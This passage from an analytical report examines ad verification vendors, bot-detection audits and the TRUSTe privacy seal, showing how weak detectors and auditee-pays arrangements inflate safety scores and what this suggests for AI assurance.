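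Several advertisers nevertheless told Adalytics that their vendors had marked every measured advertisement on the site as safe or suitable. In the archive, some of those advertisers' advertisements appeared beside explicit sexual content. On one page, 197 video advertisements with the logos of the National Football League or the betting firm FanDuel ran beside a picture from an online sex game. These advertisements apparently carried DoubleVerify's tags.

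DoubleVerify's *Statement on Adalytics Report* (2025) fairly points out that Adalytics had no data explicitly showing that ads from DoubleVerify's clients appeared beside abuse material, rather than elsewhere on a site that hosted it. DoubleVerify also said that it had blocked tens of thousands of ads from the site in the previous 30 days, and that most of the ads that did run appeared beside neutral pictures. It added that a tag may show only that the client had bought measurement without switching on blocking.

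The statement also gives the site's share of all the advertisements DoubleVerify measured in those 30 days as 0.000047 per cent. At its average pace in 2025, DoubleVerify measures about 780 billion advertisements in 30 days, so that share would be roughly 370,000 advertisements. The Current's *Ad tech pros slam brand-safety failures in wake of bombshell report* (2025) reports a similar defence from IAS, which said that the site accounted for 88,000 of the nearly 1.9 billion pages it had recently seen that could carry advertising.

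The rule about little-visited pages probably explains part of the failure. A page with a private picture and a few hundred viewers may never attract enough advertising for DoubleVerify to read it. DoubleVerify says customers can choose to avoid unread pages, and most customers of its main avoidance product do. It did not explain how unread pages count in a safety report. If they count as safe, a site full of obscure pages could score 100 per cent because DoubleVerify had not read them.

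After the story was published, IAS labelled the site's addresses ineligible for advertising. DoubleVerify blocked the site during a review, announced stricter standards for similar image hosts, and created a category that lets customers avoid all file-sharing sites. Two American senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to companies named in the report. In the letter that Senator Blackburn's office published, they asked DoubleVerify how many pages it had reported to the national centre since 2021.

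Experts who spoke to The Media Leader for *How can brands avoid advertising against CSAM?* recommended a cruder remedy, which is to advertise only on a list of approved sites. Such a list would have kept brands off this site at little cost, but it also shuts out small publishers that nobody has yet reviewed.

### When the platform supplies the data

Adalytics could do this because anyone can open a web page and read its code. Social media platforms are less open to outside checks. According to AdExchanger, the August 2024 study left out Reddit, which has far more unsuitable content than Fandom, because Reddit does not let outside vendors run their code on its pages. DoubleVerify and IAS have instead raced to sign partnerships with Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok, Meta, YouTube and Amazon.

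In this kind of partnership, the vendor depends on the platform for records of what appeared near an advertisement. The vendor can judge those records independently, but it cannot easily tell whether they are complete. If a platform left out some posts, by accident or on purpose, the vendor would give it a higher score. The platform could also give worse access to a vendor whose scores it disliked.

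This is also where DoubleVerify is expanding. A few weeks after the image-hosting report, it launched a tool that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable posts on Facebook and Instagram before their advertisements appear. DoubleVerify must have started building the tool before the report, although MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Expands Content Monitoring* presents the launch as a reaction to it. DoubleVerify's revenue from measuring social media grew 20 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as fast as its total revenue.

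### How much "99 per cent safe" leaves out

Platforms aim for a brand safety rate of at least 99 per cent, the industry's benchmark according to Fox Business' *X platform's brand safety score for advertisers hurt by error*. A platform that meets this benchmark can still show as many as ten million advertisements beside terrible posts for every billion views.

A marketer at a large brand asked Digiday what the 99 per cent was a percentage of. The vendor can count only the bad placements it finds. Suppose a platform shows a billion advertisements, ten million of them beside unsafe posts, so the true share of safe placements is 99 per cent, and the vendor never flags a harmless post.

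| Share of unsafe placements the vendor finds | Unsafe placements it reports | Safety rate it reports |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 million | 99% |
| 50% | 5 million | 99.5% |
| 10% | 1 million | 99.9% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 99.99% |

The worst detector in the table produces the best score. Real vendors also raise false alarms, which lower the rate, so a high rate may reflect a clean platform, a weak detector or both. To tell these apart, a customer would need a third party to judge a random sample of placements by hand. Advertisers told Digiday that they had asked the vendors about the sample sizes behind their figures and had not received adequate answers.

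The same question applies when an AI company reports how rarely its model misbehaves. A very low rate means little unless readers know how much of the misbehaviour the test would detect.

### The wrong scores for X

In DoubleVerify's best-known mistake, its dashboard showed advertisers too low a safety rate for X, formerly Twitter, from 24 October 2023 to 14 March 2024. The summary graphic showed the brand suitability rate instead, which is lower because it also treats posts that break an advertiser's own preferences as failures. X's head of business operations told Fox Business that the displayed scores ranged from the 70s to the 90s. According to DoubleVerify, the correct safety rate was above 99.99 per cent.

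BestMediaInfo's *DoubleVerify apologises for wrong display of X's Brand Safety Rate* reports that Mark Zagorski, DoubleVerify's chief executive, apologised to customers on 12 April 2024. He wrote in his letter that DoubleVerify discovered the error, but BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that engineers at X detected it. The correct figures were available elsewhere in the same product the whole time, so a customer who compared two screens could have spotted the problem.

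X says that the low scores drove advertisers away. They may have, but X had already lost about half of its advertising revenue by July 2023, before the error began, and advertisers had other reasons to leave. MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Confirms Misrepresentation Of X's Brand Safety Measurement* mentions two: Elon Musk, X's owner, publicly endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and the watchdog group Media Matters documented advertisements for Apple, IBM and other companies beside antisemitic posts. (X sued the group, alleging that it had falsified its research.) Nobody has published an estimate that separates the effect of the wrong graphic from that of other causes.

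The corrected score is consistent with what Media Matters found. At 99.99 per cent, 100,000 of every billion advertisements still appear in unsuitable places, more than enough for a watchdog to find and document examples. Critics also pointed out that X itself supplied the data behind the score.

X had no say in choosing DoubleVerify's software but lost money, or at least believed it did, when the software made errors. X had a strong motive to investigate and the engineers to do it. A small newspaper mistakenly rated as violent also has a motive to investigate, but it seldom has the engineers.

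### Checking advertisements in ChatGPT

On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it was developing pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS to evaluate whether advertisements in ChatGPT appear in suitable conversations. ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week and shows advertisements to some of them, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

IAS is further along than DoubleVerify. It is running a trial in the United States with a selected group of campaigns (Engage, *Integral Ad Science porta la misurazione della brand safety su ChatGPT Ads*, 2026). DoubleVerify was still developing its pilot in October, according to Rijo's *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says* (2026).

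A conversation is harder to check than a web page because it is private, happens only once, and can turn from holiday plans to a divorce in one message. OpenAI says its safeguards keep advertisements out of sensitive conversations and away from emotionally vulnerable people. In *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the chief executive of IAS says the company will assess how these safeguards perform "across a broad and evolving range of scenarios" while protecting real users' privacy.

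That wording suggests that IAS will test staged conversations, at least in part. Staged tests are useful for showing that a safeguard fails in a given situation, but they cannot show how many real advertisements ran in the wrong place, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each situation comes up. Advertisers may expect such a count, since IAS also promises them ongoing reports on placement quality.

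The arrangement is hard to judge from outside. Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* that IAS did not disclose its method, whether OpenAI sends it data on real placements, the price, or its commercial terms with OpenAI. IAS's announcement also does not name the advertisers.

DoubleVerify also sells a tool that measures how well advertisements in ChatGPT perform. OpenAI's announcement cites the tool's finding that WeightWatchers paid 15.3 per cent less for each new customer through ChatGPT than its benchmark for paid search. DoubleVerify will therefore be helping to show that advertisements in ChatGPT perform well while also assessing whether ChatGPT is suitable for brands. Both findings may be accurate, but an unfavourable finding on suitability would make the performance tool harder to sell.

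### Most customers stayed

Some customers were furious. An executive at a major brand told The Current that the services offered only "the veneer of plausible deniability". A marketer at another large company told Adalytics that the company would stop buying through vendors that let its ads reach such pages.

DoubleVerify's accounts do not show customers leaving in large numbers. Its revenue grew 15 per cent in 2024 and 14 per cent in 2025. In 2025 it kept more than 95 per cent of its revenue from existing customers, and none of its 100 largest customers left in the last quarter, according to its *DV 4Q FY25 Complete Earnings Transcript*.

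Growth has since slowed. DoubleVerify's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $205.6 million, up 9 per cent from a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*). Customers measured 11 per cent more advertisements and paid 2 per cent less per thousand. Over the first nine months of the year, revenue grew 7 per cent and the average fee fell 4 per cent.

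The falling fee is weak evidence of lost trust. It began to fall before the slowdown, and large customers may be negotiating discounts or moving to cheaper products. Google's *Updates to DoubleVerify’s standard verification pre-bid rate card in April 2025* also announces slightly higher list prices for some services, two months after the image-hosting scandal. DoubleVerify might have grown faster without the bad publicity, but its accounts don't show whether it would have.

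Customers had several reasons to stay with DoubleVerify. The same reports had criticised IAS, the obvious alternative, and DoubleVerify's filters evidently do stop many bad placements. The brand executive's remark about deniability points to a less comfortable reason. A marketing manager whose advertisement appears beside something vile is in a much better position having hired a well-known vendor than having hired nobody. The contract provides that protection even if the filter is mediocre, and buyers of AI assurance may want the same.

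A few people have proposed other ways to pay for verification. In August 2026 FouAnalytics, a rival of DoubleVerify, offered unlimited verification for a flat $2 million a year. DoubleVerify would charge that much for about 29 billion advertisements at seven cents per thousand, so the offer makes sense only for very large advertisers. Under a flat fee, the vendor no longer earns more by verifying more advertisements, but it has no new reason to check them more carefully. One brand's representative suggested to Digiday that customers could pay for each advertisement the vendor blocks, but conceded that this might cause other problems. For instance, it would reward a vendor for blocking advertisements on harmless pages, such as articles about lattes.

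### DoubleVerify's new owner

Nielsen had completed its purchase of DoubleVerify by early December 2026 for $13.60 a share, or about $2.15 billion (afaqs!, *Nielsen completes acquisition of ad verification firm DoubleVerify*, 2026). Nielsen's audience figures are the basis for pricing much of America's television advertising. DoubleVerify will keep its name and operate independently of Nielsen's other businesses.

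Nielsen's chief executive wants the combined company to serve advertisers, distributors, creators and rights holders, a group that includes both buyers and sellers of advertising. DoubleVerify already had a conflict of interest because it worked for both sides. The sale could enlarge that conflict, because a television company that buys Nielsen's ratings may now also care about DoubleVerify's ratings.

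As a listed company, DoubleVerify had to publish how much it earned from advertisers and how much from the publishers and platforms it rates. It is now private and, according to Rijo, will stop publishing its accounts, so outsiders will find it harder to tell how much it earns from each group.

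## Detecting fake advertising traffic

DoubleVerify and IAS also estimate how many views of an advertisement came from real people. Advertisers usually pay per thousand views, and a program that opens a web page can produce a view just as a reader can. The industry calls such views invalid traffic. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) sorts them into two kinds.

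- General invalid traffic is easy to find with lists and routine checks. Every browser sends websites a line of text, called a user agent, that names the software in use. Search engines and web archives usually name their bots openly, and a trade group, the IAB Tech Lab, keeps a list of the names. Other lists cover the internet addresses of data centres, where few people browse the web.
- Sophisticated invalid traffic takes deeper analysis to find. Examples include malware that opens pages on someone's home computer, bots that send an ordinary browser's user agent, and ads stacked so that a reader sees only the top one.

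Invalid traffic is not always fraud. For example, a search engine's bot visits pages to index them, but the advertiser still gets nothing when the bot loads an ad.

### Filtering before the sale and deducting afterwards

Vendors look for bots at the same two points where they check pages. Before the auction ("pre-bid"), the buying software can check the vendor's list of suspect addresses and devices. After the ad has loaded ("post-bid"), the vendor deducts bot views from the number the advertiser should pay for.

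The Media Rating Council (MRC), an American industry body that accredits measurement services, requires invalid traffic (IVT) to be deducted from reported counts but does not require it to be filtered out before bidding. Its *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) warns that refusing to bid can alert a fraudster that a bot has been detected, and the fraudster can then vary the bot until it gets through.

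Advertisers buy the filter anyway, often in addition to the deduction. In AdExchanger's *DoubleVerify CEO Mark Zagorski*, Zagorski calls this a "belt-and-suspenders approach" and says the two checks together catch more than either alone.

### The Adalytics study of March 2025

Adalytics, the start-up behind the brand safety studies, tested these filters in *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, published on 28 March 2025. Some of its clients were paying millions of dollars a year to avoid bots, but their logs and invoices suggested that they had still paid for ads shown to bots that identified themselves as bots. Some brands' ads had reportedly even reached a bot that their own verification vendor ran to classify pages.

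It is hard to prove that a given view came from a bot. Adalytics avoided the problem by using the records of three bots, so every view in its data was certainly fake.

| Source of the visits | Purpose | Does the bot name itself? |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP Archive | Records how websites are built, from Google's data centres | Yes, and the industry list has included it since 2013 |
| URLScan.io | Opens web addresses to check whether they are malicious | Usually not |
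| An unnamed company | Visits about seven million websites a month for "benign" reasons | No |

The records included millions of ads from thousands of brands shown to bots between 2019 and 2025, according to AdExchanger's *Adalytics*. In June 2023, for example, URLScan's bot opened msn.com and received a recruiting ad for the US Navy. The ad's code contained a billing label like those in the brand safety study, "charge-allDoubleVerifyBotAvoidance".

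Adalytics could measure one IAS product directly, because IAS's tool for publishers sends each visitor's browser its verdict on whether the visitor is a bot. The tool labelled HTTP Archive's bot as human 16 per cent of the time (the study's summary gives 17 per cent) and URLScan's bot as human 77 per cent of the time. Its verdicts also varied within a single URLScan visit to a Swiss news site, when it labelled the same bot "bot" 40 times and "human" 17 times.

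Bots sometimes received ads even after a detection tool had correctly identified them. On a TripAdvisor page, IAS's tool identified the bot, but the bot still received an Air New Zealand ad. The ad's code included a billing label for IAS's own bot filter.

In an analysis that a publisher ran and gave to AdExchanger, DoubleVerify's publisher tool labelled URLScan's bot as human 21 per cent of the time. Adalytics published no such rates for DoubleVerify.

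The study shows that ads loaded for bots, but not who paid for them, since a vendor may have deducted the views later. The invoices that prompted the study were private, and Adalytics left them out of its results. Adalytics also makes no claim about how common the problem is or which company was at fault. On the day the study came out, Senator Mark Warner asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the verification vendors.

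### DoubleVerify's reply

DoubleVerify's *Statement on Adalytics' GIVT Report* (2025), issued the same day, said the company had correctly identified the bot in every example it had seen before publication. DoubleVerify (2025) published a longer rebuttal with six main points ten days later.

1. Advertisers do not pay for general invalid traffic. If the filter misses a bot, DoubleVerify removes the view afterwards from the count of billable views.
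2. More than 90 per cent of the published examples involved URLScan, which does not name itself and is not on the industry list. Adalytics had nonetheless promoted the study as an analysis of "declared bot traffic".
3. The "charge" label is not DoubleVerify's code. The buying platform writes it, and in at least one case the label appeared although the advertiser had not switched on the filter or paid for it.
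4. DoubleVerify looked up all 115 examples. It found no sign of its own tags in 62 of them. It matched 43 to its records and found that it had marked every one of those views as invalid after the ad ran. The other 10 included views too old for its records.
5. In the 27 examples from 2024, the filter was off or suppressed, for instance because someone was testing a campaign.
6. The problem is small. Technical limits stop DoubleVerify from filtering some general invalid traffic before the sale, but this affects less than 0.3 per cent of views.

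The points about URLScan and the label are strong. A bot that poses as an ordinary Chrome browser is harder to detect than one that identifies itself as a bot, and AdExchanger corrected its article on this. The label was the main evidence that particular advertisers had paid for a filter that failed. But neither point explains why IAS's tool missed HTTP Archive's bot, which does identify itself.

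DoubleVerify checked the 115 examples against its own records, and no outsider has published a repeat of that check. Even its figure of 0.3 per cent would amount to as many as 28 billion views across the 9.5 trillion ads it measured in 2025.

DoubleVerify's reply mostly addresses whether it eventually caught the bots, whereas Adalytics asked whether the filter had stopped them. DoubleVerify could be right about the deductions even if some customers got little from the filter. Three people on the buying side told AdExchanger that advertisers pay the filter's fee whether or not someone later credits them for the bot views. In AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?*, the head of one advertising agency adds that a vendor's refund does not cover other costs, such as media and data.

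### The lawsuit

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in federal court in Maryland in May 2025. It alleged that Adalytics had published the findings to promote its own services by disparaging a competitor (ExchangeWire's *Digest*, 2025).

Adalytics asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that DoubleVerify "does not dispute the core factual finding" that ads reached bots (MediaPost's *Adalytics To Judge*). It also said that it had studied only pre-bid services and had never stated that DoubleVerify's customers paid for specific bot views. DoubleVerify answered that leaving out the later deductions made the study misleading (MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Battles Adalytics Over 'Bot' Report*).

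On 27 April 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang let most of DoubleVerify's lawsuit against Adalytics go ahead, including the claims of defamation and false advertising. He dismissed a claim that Adalytics had interfered with DoubleVerify's business relationships, but DoubleVerify may revise and refile it (MediaPost, *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*).

The ruling did not decide whether the study was wrong, because the judge had to assume at this stage that DoubleVerify's allegations were true. He did not find all of them "overly compelling" (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*). To win its false advertising claim, DoubleVerify must still prove that Adalytics published the study for commercial reasons.

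Adalytics ended its study with pages of caveats, but the judge found that none specifically disclaimed the implication that DoubleVerify objects to. He also declined to treat the study as protected scientific opinion, partly because Adalytics had published it on its own website without peer review. DoubleVerify also alleged that Adalytics had sent a draft to journalists but never asked DoubleVerify for comment. An AI evaluator that publishes criticism of a competitor could face a similar suit, and asking the competitor for comment first would be a simple precaution.

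### What nobody has settled

The most important open question is how often advertisers ended up paying for bot views. DoubleVerify supplies a corrected count, but other companies bill for the ad space. One buyer told AdExchanger that they doubted the refunds were accurate. To find out, someone would have to trace a random sample of bot views to invoices. Many advertisers cannot do this because they never receive records of individual views.

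It is also unclear why bots that name themselves got through. The people AdExchanger interviewed suggested several causes:

- The buying platform may not use the user agent. The Trade Desk, a large buying platform, described IAS's filter as working at the user-agent level, but a buyer said that the platform had no function for excluding a view on that basis.
- The vendor may check only a sample. A former IAS employee reported seeing the company run its bot detection on only half of views. The MRC says that none of the invalid-traffic services it accredits use sampling.
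- The vendor's list of internet addresses may be out of date.
- The vendor may let some bots through on purpose, to study them.

A bot-detection specialist told AdExchanger that neither sampling nor deliberate study could explain such inconsistent results over three years, and called them "a detection failure".

Adalytics has not publicly named its third bot, so nobody can repeat that part of the study.

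### Why a worse detector reports less fraud

A weak detector makes a campaign's fraud rate look better than it is, as it does with a brand safety rate, while false alarms push the reported fraud up. Suppose a campaign gets a million views, of which 20,000, or 2 per cent, are fake. Two detectors each wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of the 980,000 real views, but one catches 90 per cent of the fake views and the other catches half. The reported fraud rate would be about 2.3 per cent with the first detector and 1.5 per cent with the second.

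| | Catches 90% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fake views caught | 18,000 | 10,000 |
| Real views wrongly flagged | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Total reported as fake | 22,900 | 14,900 |
| Reported fraud rate | 2.29% | 1.49% |
| Fake views missed | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The marketing manager who bought the campaign may well prefer the weaker detector's report.

In general, if *p* is the true share of fake views, *s* the share of them that the detector catches, and *f* the share of real views it wrongly flags, then

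reported rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The buyer usually sees only the reported rate. A report of 1.49 per cent could come from the weak detector in a campaign with 2 per cent fake views, or from the good detector in a campaign with 1.1 per cent.

A tester can estimate the missing number, *s*, by using known bots. If the tester sends a thousand bot visits to a page and the vendor flags 840, *s* is 84 per cent for that kind of bot. Adalytics' study is valuable mainly because it did this at scale. But the result applies only to bots like those tested, as the gap between IAS's results for HTTP Archive and URLScan shows. Estimating *f* would take a similar test with known humans. Adalytics did not run one, so a detector that flagged every visitor as a bot would have got a perfect score in its study.

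### Who checks the detectors

The Media Rating Council (MRC), whose members include media companies, advertisers and advertising agencies, runs an accreditation programme with about 110 products. Independent accountants audit each accredited service every year. They inspect code, test the vendor's controls and confirm that the vendor applies the industry's lists of bots and data centres.

The vendor pays for its own audit, which can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, according to Adalytics. This is a form of the auditee-pays model with a safeguard, because the MRC sets the standard and its members, who include the vendors' customers, review the audits. The cost may keep competitors out. One brand executive complained to AdExchanger that all the MRC did was make sure "that I only have two options", meaning DoubleVerify and IAS.

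Accreditation covers less than a buyer might assume. The auditors do not examine bills or check whether a buying platform acted on the vendor's warnings. The MRC accredits individual products, not whole companies. As of April 2025, it had accredited DoubleVerify's pre-bid detection but not IAS's, which IAS planned to submit for audit that year. The MRC had not accredited either company's tools for publishers.

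The accreditation standard generally treats errors as material once they reach 5 per cent of reported activity. In the campaign above, a detector that caught no bots would misclassify only 2 per cent of views, which is below that threshold. Vendors must still have controls for smaller errors, but the threshold is better suited to counts of total views than to counts of fake views.

The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG) has certified companies against fraud since 2016. A certified company must filter every ad transaction it handles for both kinds of invalid traffic, before or after the sale. As a trade group, TAG presumably depends on money from the industry it certifies.

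TAG cites statistics as proof that its programme works. According to TAG's *US Ad Industry Extends Success in Fight Against Fraud* (2024), invalid traffic in certified American channels stayed below 1 per cent for a fourth year. In Europe, TAG found 62 per cent less invalid traffic in certified channels than in others. Using data from DoubleVerify, IAS and two other vendors, TAG (2025) puts the rate of invalid traffic in channels with no protection at 10.36 per cent.

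These comparisons may reflect a real benefit of certification, but companies with little fraud may also be more willing to seek it. A reported rate below 1 per cent, like any other, also depends on the detector's accuracy. If a detector missed 77 per cent of bots, as IAS's publisher tool did with URLScan, and had the 0.5 per cent false alarm rate assumed above, it would report 0.95 per cent fraud in a campaign where the true figure was 2 per cent.

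Nobody can yet say whether accredited products did better than unaccredited ones. The published miss rates of 16, 21 and 77 per cent all come from publisher tools that the MRC had not accredited. For accredited products, DoubleVerify says it tested itself after the study and caught every known bot once the ad had run. The MRC admits that "a material amount" of sophisticated invalid traffic very likely goes undetected.

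The MRC criticised Adalytics for misunderstanding the MRC's rules and never contacting it, but said it would add some of the study's observations to its required tests. Meanwhile, in a letter dated a week after the study, the MRC continued to accredit HUMAN, a bot-detection company whose partners had shown ads to the bots (Media Rating Council (2025)). That decision is defensible because HUMAN only advises the platforms, which decide whether to bid.

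Auditors could also test vendors without warning. In 2016 the fraud researcher Shailin Dhar bought a website, filled it with stolen articles, installed several vendors' tags and paid for bot visits. According to Adalytics, IAS's filter caught 17 per cent of the bot visits. Dhar has also criticised Adalytics, calling another of its studies "a hit-piece masked as a research report", according to DoubleVerify.

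### Methbot and 3ve

Vendors have a better record of exposing organised fraud. In December 2016 White Ops, now called HUMAN, exposed Methbot, a scheme whose operators used rented servers to imitate people watching video ads on well-known websites. They disguised the servers' internet addresses as those of home users, so checking the addresses against a list of data centres would not have exposed the fraud. White Ops also worked with Google and others to uncover 3ve, whose operators controlled more than 1.7 million infected computers.

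In November 2018 American prosecutors announced charges against eight men over the two schemes. They said Methbot had cost businesses more than $7 million and 3ve more than $29 million. White Ops had estimated Methbot was making $3 million to $5 million a day. The gap between the two Methbot figures is a reason to be cautious about damage estimates from companies that sell protection.

A jury convicted Methbot's leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, in 2021. DoubleVerify says its evidence and its technology chief's testimony were instrumental in the conviction. More recently, the company exposed a group of white-noise apps, some of them for young children, that each took at least $225,000 a month from unprotected advertisers.

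Vendors have good reasons to do this work well. Catching a criminal brings publicity and new customers, and few clients will object. Zhukov's lawyers could also challenge the evidence in court, but an advertiser who receives a monthly fraud rate seldom has the data to question it.

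## Privacy seals and the TRUSTe case

A website that buys a privacy seal pays for a check on itself, whereas advertisers pay brand safety and bot detection vendors to check other companies' pages. The certifier licenses the site to display a badge about how it handles personal data. Visitors, who neither choose nor pay the certifier, may use the badge to decide whether to give the site an address or a card number.

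TRUSTe was the best-known seller of these badges. The entrepreneur Charles Jennings and Lori Fena, who chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, founded it as a non-profit in 1997, according to Xconomy's *The VeriSign of Privacy?* (2011). Sites could show the seal if they published a privacy policy and paid a licence fee. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), by the economist Benjamin Edelman, is the most detailed study of the seal. It notes that TRUSTe at first set no rules for what the policy had to contain. A site could apparently have earned the seal even if its policy disclosed that it sold all its data about visitors.

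In July 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation. But in October the EFF told the FTC it was "time to move away from a strict self-regulation approach".

### From non-profit to venture-backed company

Fran Maier, who joined TRUSTe in 2001 and became its chief executive, told Xconomy that licensing revenue grew from $1 million that year to $5 million by 2006. TRUSTe (2007) put the figure at $4.4 million and counted 2,490 participating sites. Sites paid between $500 and $25,000, depending on their revenue, according to the consultancy Galexia (2008).

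TRUSTe also took sponsorship from AOL, Intuit and Microsoft. Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008) criticises TRUSTe for failing to act in several high-profile cases involving Microsoft and AOL. Seal programmes denied that fees or sponsorship affected their decisions.

Maier wanted to make TRUSTe a for-profit company because its staff did most of the work by hand and it could not afford engineers to automate that work. A competitor, ScanAlert, sold a "Hacker Safe" badge and ran tests that showed customers how much the badge raised their sales. TRUSTe's board was sceptical, and Maier says she had to threaten to resign. Most clients told her they did not care about TRUSTe's non-profit status. TRUSTe made the change in July 2008 and raised $10 million from the investors Accel and Baseline.

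ScanAlert's sales pitch suggests that many sites wanted a badge to bring in customers, which they could measure. They had less reason to care whether the certifier caught other sites misbehaving. Galexia found one privacy seal at the low end of the market that cost a one-time fee of $49 and involved no checks.

### Edelman's comparison of certified and uncertified sites

Edelman tested whether sites with TRUSTe's seal were safer than others. He matched about half a million of the most popular websites, ranked by traffic from a large American internet provider, against TRUSTe's member list from January 2006.

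His evidence of how the sites behaved came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tests websites automatically. Its software enters a new email address into each sign-up form and counts the messages that arrive. It also downloads the programs a site offers, installs each on a separate virtual computer and scans for spyware. Other tests look for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
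|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

Edelman uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out when a seal should reassure anyone. The condition is simple:

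P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For a privacy seal to be a sign of trustworthiness, trustworthy sites must be more likely than untrustworthy ones to hold it. In Edelman's data, 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites (0.17 per cent) held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy sites (0.38 per cent). A well-informed visitor should therefore have treated the seal as a mild warning, although about 95 per cent of the sites that showed it were trustworthy.

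TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a page of plain text can. So Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The estimated effect was smaller but still statistically significant. The result also held when he controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org.

TRUSTe's membership seems to have got worse as it grew. None of the 61 sites on its list in July 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 per cent of 1,467 sites in January 2000 and 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had no safety tests from the earlier years, so he assumed that any site SiteAdvisor now rated badly had always been untrustworthy.

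The 3.4 per cent for January 2006 is lower than the 5.4 per cent in the table, presumably because it covers TRUSTe's whole list, not only the popular sites. About 53 of the 1,554 sites were untrustworthy, barely more than the 50 among the popular ones. The claim that certified sites were twice as likely to be untrustworthy therefore applies to popular websites, and the gap may have been smaller among less popular ones.

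### Why doubtful sites wanted the badge

Adverse selection probably explains the pattern. Microsoft did not need a seal to convince people it was a real company. An unknown site offering free gifts had much more to gain from one, especially once visitors had seen the same seal on Microsoft's pages. One such site, Maxmoolah, held TRUSTe's seal for at least 13 months. In testing, one email address given to the site received 485 emails a week.

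Strict entry rules could have kept such sites out, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It also had a financial reason not to check more closely. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that certifiers earned a fee only when they issued a certificate.

TRUSTe rarely removed members after certifying them. Edelman cites two revocations in TRUSTe's first ten years. He also counted 3,416 complaints from users since January 2003 and found no case in TRUSTe's published reports where a complaint had forced a member to change anything.

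The number of complaints makes TRUSTe look worse than it should, because most people who complained seem to have wanted customer service. Of the 3,257 complaints in TRUSTe's breakdown for the 2006 financial year, 635 were about accounts and passwords, and another 425 were illegible, nonsensical or too vague to classify. Only 13 alleged that a site had violated its privacy policy.

According to Edelman, TRUSTe mishandled at least one serious complaint. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet, which offered free iPods, and cleared the company. New York's attorney general later accused Gratis of selling the personal details of 7.2 million users in breach of its own policy. Gratis maintained its innocence, according to Datamation. TRUSTe says it expelled the company before New York sued.

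Edelman suggests that many visitors were slow to learn to ignore the seal or never did, which would explain why sites kept paying for it even if it was a warning sign. Hundreds of sites renewed each year, and any of them could have tested the seal by showing it to only some visitors, so they probably found that it worked.

### The stricter competitor

BBBOnline was the online programme of the Better Business Bureau, a network of American organisations that handle complaints about local businesses. To get its privacy seal, a company had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules on its privacy policy and practices. The seal cost up to $7,000 a year, similar to the $7,999 that Edelman gives for TRUSTe.

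Only three of BBBOnline's 287 sites in Edelman's data were untrustworthy. That is encouraging but could be luck, because 287 sites picked at random would have had about a 7 per cent chance of including three or fewer untrustworthy ones. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnline is negative, though it is not statistically significant either. The evidence that TRUSTe's seal was a bad sign is stronger than the evidence that BBBOnline's was a good one.

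BBBOnline, the stricter seal, also failed commercially. It had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote. It later stopped accepting new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. By 2008 TRUSTe was the only large privacy seal left, according to Galexia (2008). This is discouraging for anyone hoping to sell strict certificates for AI products in a voluntary market.

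The Better Business Bureau had more success with its "reliability" seal, which had some 50,000 members. It scrutinised each of them less than the members of its privacy programme, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy.

### TRUSTe's reply to the study

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when an early version of the study came out. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also called SiteAdvisor a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy.

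The objection to SiteAdvisor is partly valid. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid it to offer spyware, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests and still comply with everything TRUSTe had certified. Edelman answers that visitors read the seal as a general sign of good behaviour and did not know what the rules left out. Another reason for caution is that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. An earlier study by Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon, which Edelman cites, looked directly at privacy. They scored 200 sites by hand and found that certified sites' policies allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites.

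TRUSTe's claim that every applicant had to improve is harder to test. Edelman compared certified sites with other sites, not with their own past behaviour, so his results don't rule out that TRUSTe made bad sites somewhat better. Carolyn Hodge, TRUSTe's marketing director, wrote under the reply that Edelman's role was to "weed out the bad guys" while TRUSTe's was to make companies change. That is a reasonable aim for a consultant, but visitors could not tell from the badge whether a company was good or was a bad one that had improved a little.

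TRUSTe also answered on the four certified sites that Edelman had criticised by name:

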